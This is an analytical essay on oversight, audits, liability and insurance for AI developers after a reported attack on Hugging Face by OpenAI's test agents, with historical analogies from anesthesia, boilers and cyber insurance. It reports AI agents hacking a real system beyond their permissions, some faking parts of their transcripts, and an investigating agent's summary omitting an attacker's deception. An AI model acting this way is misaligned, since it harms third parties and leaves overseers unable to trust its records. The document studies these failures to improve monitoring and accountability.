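No agency has a comparable right to investigate an AI developer's agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research could study OpenAI's records only because OpenAI agreed.

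| | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | By law | By invitation |
| Scope | The NTSB decides | Seven questions about June 26 to July 13, agreed with OpenAI |
| Time | Often a year or more | Six days on site |
| Records | Can demand them | Could request them |
| Control of the text | The NTSB, within legal limits on trade secrets | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information |
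| Funding | Public money | No fee, but about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models |

OpenAI was more generous than it had to be on some of these points. The first visit was scheduled for two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. The number of transcripts they could examine grew from about 285 to 1,300. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers.

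The scope was a more serious limit. Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already published for this kind of inquiry, and OpenAI added one about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behavior. The Decoder reports that METR had wanted such investigations to establish which safeguards were active. The agreement with OpenAI ruled out assessing how well its safeguards had worked, how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The inquiry is therefore a good source on what the agents did, but outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI to learn why nobody was monitoring them.

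The investigators couldn't question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also had too many transcripts to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents. These ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. In one case, an agent's write-up did not make clear that an attacker's behavior was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed this and saw no evidence that the omission was deliberate, but they could check only a fraction of such summaries.

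Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the exercise set an "excellent precedent". They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes otherwise. They also acknowledge that METR needs good relations with the companies it studies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This concern influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

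Critics replied that the team was too small and its brief too narrow. Some objected to calling the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could take credit for outside scrutiny while deciding what the investigators would examine and whether to invite them again. Most of the criticism concerned OpenAI rather than the investigators, whose work several critics praised. One critic wanted developers to give a neutral body the kind of access the NTSB has.

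The terms were better than those of an earlier review. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the open model gpt-oss-120b, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In 2026 OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, so readers could at least see the restrictions.

The investigators worry about losing future invitations, much as auditors in Gujarat risked losing future business. An auditor who reported a violation risked only one client among many, but METR studies only a handful of large developers, so each invitation matters more to it. Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves this one in place. A law that gave investigators a right of entry after serious incidents would help address it.

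### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill proposed in Congress, would introduce regular outside checks on AI developers. Licensed private organizations would verify developers' safety practices. The Act would also require developers to report incidents, and it is a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its requirements depend on the developer's size and include independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors and had not become law by early December.

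Fathom (2026), an organization that supports the bill, calls it the most complete federal framework yet for third-party verification. OpenAI supports it too, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This is useful, but a developer's support for audits is easier to interpret once the law specifies who chooses the auditor.

Licensing didn't stop auditors in Gujarat from filing false reports. They needed certification from the regulator and had to renew it every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reporting.

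Supporters of AI audits often point to accounting. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work much like financial accounting firms. Accounting is a good model for keeping records but a weaker one for independence, because public companies still pay the firms that audit their accounts. When Congress reformed the system in 2002, three former heads of the SEC recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out.

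Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that, without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight under the bill begins too late. Auditors who arrive months after a test can examine only what the developer kept. OpenAI had kept its agents' transcripts, but some agents had faked parts of theirs. Developers would need to store a copy where neither the agents nor the team running the test could alter it.

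Auditors also have to know what to measure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. This is a serious problem for an auditor asked to certify that a model is safe, but much less of one for an auditor asked whether a monitor was running on a particular test, who received its alerts, and what that person did.

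The Gujarat rules could work for those narrower questions. A regulator could collect a fee from every large developer, pay verifiers from the fund, assign them by lottery and have a second team repeat a fifth of their checks. The lottery would be less effective if few firms were qualified. With only three, a developer would have a one-in-three chance each year of getting the same firm as the year before, and the firms might still hope to sell the developer other services. The law could forbid such sales.

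## Liability, insurance and professional standards

Even after an auditor discovers that a company isn't running a monitor, the company may still go without one if other people would bear most of the loss from an accident. Courts, insurers and professions can each shift more of that loss onto the company. A court can order the company to pay victims after an accident. An insurer charges the company beforehand and can charge less if it runs a monitor. A profession defines what a competent practitioner does, which helps courts decide who was careless and helps insurers decide what to ask for.

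Insurance by itself can make a company less careful. Suppose the company in the worked example would have to pay for 40% of any loss, so its $2 million monitor saves it $4 million a year. If an insurer covers the company's whole share for a flat premium, the monitor saves the insurer $4 million and the company nothing. An insured company gains from the check only when

c < m + u × s × p × q × L

where m is the yearly discount for running the check and u is the share of its liability that the policy leaves uncovered. With u at 10%, the monitor saves the company $400,000 directly, so the insurer has to offer a discount of more than $1.6 million. It can afford to, because the monitor saves it $3.6 million.

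Drivers seem to take less care when they are insured. In a 2004 study of American states, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia concluded that wider car insurance coverage and laws reducing drivers' liability for accidents had both led to more traffic deaths.

### Suffocation in the operating room

In the early 1980s, American anesthesiologists had instruments that could warn of a fatal mistake, but many didn't use them on every patient. During general anesthesia, anesthesiologists often paralyze the patient's muscles and supply oxygen through a tube in the windpipe. If the tube goes into the wrong passage or a hose comes loose, the paralyzed patient can't gasp or move and can suffer brain damage within minutes.

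The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Settlement Little Comfort to Invalid's Family* describes how David Berg, a fit man, suffered severe brain damage during an operation. His family's lawyer compared it to suffocation. Two surgeons, two nurses and an anesthesiologist were in the room, and at least five more medical staff came in, but none could save him.

*The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* (Islam and Auerbach) cites estimates that general anesthesia killed about 5,000 Americans a year in the 1970s and half that number in the 1980s. On April 22, 1982, the ABC program *20/20* told viewers that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage that year. *Looking Back* (Pierce, 2007) calls the broadcast a watershed. Pierce, who was a senior officer of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1982, responded by setting up a committee on patient safety.

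Anesthesiologists also had a financial reason to act. They made up about 4% of American physicians but accounted for nearly 8% of the malpractice claims closed in 1970, according to Medical Economics. By 1985 their average premium was $18,112.

Harvard's teaching hospitals owned their malpractice insurer, so they paid for their own accidents. The insurer asked whether the worst accidents were preventable, and a committee of anesthesiologists reviewed past claims to find out. *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) lists the rules that followed. An anesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. Any patient on a ventilator needed an alarm to detect a loose hose.

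The hospitals adopted these rules in mid-1985. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes them as affordable and reports that the expected resistance did not occur. One reason may be that the doctors wrote the rules themselves, at a time when they feared outsiders would impose worse ones. The ASA adopted national standards in 1986, and nearly all American anesthesiologists came to follow them, although no law required it.

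Insurers then began offering discounts to doctors who complied. *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports the discounts below. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and a capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in their breath.

| State | Discount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 15–20%, plus a lower risk rating | Follow the ASA standards and use both devices where appropriate |
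| Texas | 6% in 1987, later 25% | Follow the ASA standards |
| Alabama | 20% | Use both devices and document it |
| Louisiana | 20% | Use an oximeter, which the insurer required |
| Colorado | None | Voluntary guidelines |

In Massachusetts, a participating anesthesiologist's premium fell from $24,268 before the 1988 reduction to about $13,800 in 1990. The 20% discount alone was worth about $3,400 that year. If an oximeter cost $4,000 and lasted five years, the discount would have paid for it more than four times over. But hospitals usually bought the equipment, so a doctor who wanted the discount might have had to persuade an administrator to spend the money.

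Some insurers went beyond discounts. *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*, in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter, describes a California insurer that was writing the ASA standards into its policies. The insurer thought anesthesiologists had realized that they had to help control their losses to remain insurable.

### Counting accidents that hardly ever happen

Eichhorn (2010), who chaired the Harvard committee, credits the profession's combined efforts with a 10- to 20-fold fall in deaths and catastrophic injuries among healthy patients in *The APSF at 25 Pioneering Success in Safety, But Challenges Remain*. The monitors' contribution to that fall is much harder to establish.

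In 1989 Eichhorn reviewed more than a million operations at the nine Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. He found 11 major accidents due solely to anesthesia, eight of which came from a failure to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen. Only one of the 11 happened after the hospitals adopted the standards, but those years made up only about a quarter of the period. Even if the standards had made no difference, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of seeing one accident or none in those years.

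Malpractice claims support the same conclusion, but they are also imperfect evidence. In *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, Pierce reports 27 major claims for oxygen loss at the main Massachusetts insurer in the 18 months to the end of 1986, and none in 1988. Turpin gives an earlier average of only six to eight a year, but also reports none in 1988. Claims often arrive long after an operation, so the sudden drop to zero may partly reflect timing. Six claims arrived in late 1987, all involving anesthesiologists outside the discount program who hadn't made full use of the two devices. But doctors who volunteered for the program may already have been more careful.

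Anesthesia was also improving before the standards. *Anesthesia Claims Decrease* (Wood, 1986) reports that claims against American physicians rose by 76.3% between 1979 and 1985, but those against anesthesiologists rose more slowly. Pierce mentions better training and better-qualified practitioners as other possible causes. In Colorado, claims fell even though the insurer offered no discount and didn't require anyone to follow its guidelines.

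A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. In a Danish trial published in 1993, Moller and colleagues assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or go without. Doctors using the oximeter diagnosed 19 times as many cases of low blood oxygen, and they changed their patients' care in response. Yet 10% of the monitored patients had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Equal numbers died in the hospital.

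The trial is good evidence that oximeters don't prevent many ordinary complications. Its results are compatible with anything from a drop in the complication rate of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.4. But it was far too small to show whether oximeters prevent the disasters that had worried Harvard's insurer. Before the standards, Harvard's hospitals had roughly one major accident per 75,000 operations. At that rate, there was only a 13% chance of one or more among the trial's roughly 10,400 unmonitored patients. To show that oximeters prevented such accidents, a trial would need about six in the unmonitored group and none in the monitored group, which would take about 450,000 patients in each. Islam and Auerbach also suspect that an adequate trial may not be feasible.

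The trial also tested only one device, whereas Harvard's standards mainly required continuous monitoring of breathing and circulation and let doctors choose among several methods. Danish patients without an oximeter still had trained staff and other equipment. In *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring*, Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues (2014) reviewed five trials and found no evidence that oximeters improved outcomes, but thought they might help more where care is poorer. About nine in ten of the patients in these five trials came from the Danish one, so the review adds little independent evidence.

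In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anesthesiologists reviewed 1,175 closed malpractice claims from 17 insurers to look for preventable injuries. They concluded that using an oximeter and a capnograph together could be expected to help prevent injuries. Closed claims provide many examples of rare disasters, but hindsight may have made the missing monitors seem more important than they were.

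The monitors probably prevented some rare catastrophes, since an alarm for a loose hose should catch at least a few. Nobody knows whether they account for most of the improvement or only a small part. An AI developer would have the same trouble judging a monitor by counting disasters. But it can also test the monitor with simulated attacks, whereas anesthesiologists couldn't cut off a patient's oxygen to test an alarm.

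### Boiler inspectors and login questionnaires

Boiler explosions were much more common than major anesthesia accidents at Harvard, so insurers had more cases to learn from. In April 1865, exploding boilers destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people. The following year, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut. In England, the Manchester Steam Users' Association had been inspecting its members' boilers since the 1850s.

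The Hartford company sold inspection and insurance together. Its engineers looked for corrosion, cracks and faulty safety valves, and it could refuse to cover an owner who wouldn't repair a dangerous boiler. It spent much of its premium income on inspections, because it had to pay if an inspector missed a defect. Gujarat's pollution auditors, by contrast, lost nothing when a plant they had passed turned out to be dirty.

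Insured boilers could have had a better record even if the inspections were useless, because the company could turn away the worst ones. Insurance had produced inspectors and experience, but owners who didn't want an inspector could go uninsured, so covering every boiler required a law. In March 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then introduced boiler rules, and by 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had published a code that other states could adopt.

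Cyber insurers have relied more on questionnaires. After heavy losses to ransomware in 2020 and 2021, many refused to sell or renew a policy unless the customer used a second login step, the control missing from Change Healthcare's portal. A 2023 Microsoft study of its own customers found that this step cut the risk of an account break-in by more than 99%. That same year, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' questionnaire answers with their claims and found that companies using the step broadly were only about 29% less likely to suffer a successful attack.

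Both results could be right, because Microsoft measured the risk to one account, while a company may have thousands of accounts and other weaknesses unrelated to passwords. Some companies may also have claimed more protection than they had. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics manufacturer, International Control Services. The company had said it used the second step for remote access, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that the second step protected only the firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy.

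Unlike a boiler inspector, who would have found this kind of gap before an accident, Travelers found it only after the attack. Canceling the policy saved the insurer money but could not prevent the attack. Neither study establishes how many companies added the second step because an insurer demanded it, so the effect of insurers' demands on break-ins is still uncertain.

### The legal cases against OpenAI

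OpenAI's legal exposure grew quickly after it announced the Hugging Face attack. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, including any complaints about safeguards, and warned that a court could penalize it if it didn't. They also asked it to stop running tests like ExploitGym until it could show they were under control.

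The Alabama Attorney General then issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) under the state's deceptive trade practices law, demanding a detailed account of the safety measures around the test and the names of all staff who had raised concerns about the safety of any model testing. The answers could show whether anyone at OpenAI had asked for a monitor on ExploitGym, which is unclear from the company's technical report.

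California's attorney general announced a subpoena of OpenAI at the start of October (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). Delaware had also served one by early November, a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California then sued, and OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). OpenAI has a point, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing (Axios). But neither company has disclosed anything like the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents.

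The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit also relies on a state law that took effect in January and prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

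The new law rules out one defense but doesn't settle the case. It covers harm to the plaintiff, which here is a legal nonprofit, not Hugging Face. The computer crime law also applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission or causes someone else to. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards. Staff saw disallowed internet access in late May but didn't learn of the attack on Hugging Face until it was over. A court would have to decide whether knowing about the earlier behavior is enough to meet that standard.

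A liability rule that depends on what a company knew can discourage monitoring, much as a duty to report can. Ordinary negligence law reduces this problem because courts consider what a reasonable company would have done. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found the owner careless because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer therefore can't rely on the defense that its rivals weren't monitoring their tests either.

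Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force for this reason. This slightly overstates their effect, since a court may consider such a standard without treating it as decisive. A clear professional standard would still give companies a strong reason to comply. In the example with a 40% share, the company expects to pay $8 million a year without the monitor. If courts treat the monitor as all that reasonable care requires, installing it reduces the expected payments to zero.

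Under strict liability, the company would pay for harm no matter how careful it had been. Installing the monitor would save the company only $4 million, because it would still pay for the accidents the monitor missed. But the company would have a reason to look for further checks that aren't in any standard. This matters in AI, where a list of required checks may be out of date within months.

The threat of a lawsuit can also make it harder for a company to learn. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who respond to computer break-ins and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports, in case a court later made the company hand them over. An OpenAI manager who has read Alabama's subpoena might similarly prefer staff to raise concerns by phone. The attorneys general told OpenAI not to punish employees who report unlawful or harmful activities,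 but this doesn't ensure that employees put their concerns in writing.

### Pricing a risk with almost no history

Some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A developer that can't insure a loss keeps a direct reason to prevent it, but victims may have trouble collecting compensation.

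Other companies sell new cover for AI risks. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies in 2025 for losses from AI tools that malfunction. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for AI agents, an approach much closer to the Hartford boiler company's. Both mainly serve businesses that sell or use AI products. Leading AI developers have more difficulty finding enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

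AI insurers lack the claims history that insurers had for anesthesia. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* (Whitcher, Ream et al., 1988) found about 1.5 paid claims per 10,000 anesthetic procedures. An insurer that covered a million procedures would have seen about 150 claims, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. An insurer that has seen one serious AI accident in a year can't tell whether to expect one every 40 years or five a year. AI risk is also harder to spread, because an anesthesiologist's mistake usually harms one patient, while a flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

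The cost of each accident is uncertain too. Nobody has published the total losses from the Hugging Face attack. Alabama has subpoenaed records of all those losses, and the records would be useful to an insurer if they became public.

Insurers also have no agreed list of checks to ask for, but they could start by asking whether every hacking test has a monitor, who receives its alerts and when someone last tested it with a simulated attack. They wouldn't need to know exactly how much the answers should change the premium. The Texas insurer started with a 6% discount for anesthesiologists and raised it as claims fell.

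A large AI developer may decline to buy insurance, but few American hospitals would let an uninsured anesthesiologist work. In a 2024 paper, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory insurance and strict liability for developers. He also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic, because no company could pay for the catastrophe itself. Suppose one serious failure in 50 causes $500 billion in damage, and the company can pay only $50 billion. Courts would have to charge the company about $9 billion for each of the 49 smaller failures to make it take the other $450 billion into account.

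A penalty that large would make companies take near misses seriously, but it would also give companies a strong reason to hide them. Courts would have to estimate how close each failure came to disaster. The US Supreme Court also generally limits punitive damages to less than ten times the actual harm. Legislatures would probably have to change the law before Weil's proposal could work as intended.

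Kierans and colleagues recommend tying a liability cap to safety certification. They draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry must pay after an accident. A cap can attract insurers and encourage companies to seek certification, but it also reduces the share of the worst losses that companies pay. With a $10 billion cap, the developer in the last example would pay 2% of the losses from a $500 billion disaster instead of 10%.

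The nuclear system partly makes up for this by charging every reactor owner when one owner's accident costs more than that owner's insurance covers. If AI developers had a similar arrangement, Anthropic would have had a financial reason to ask whether anyone was monitoring OpenAI's ExploitGym runs.
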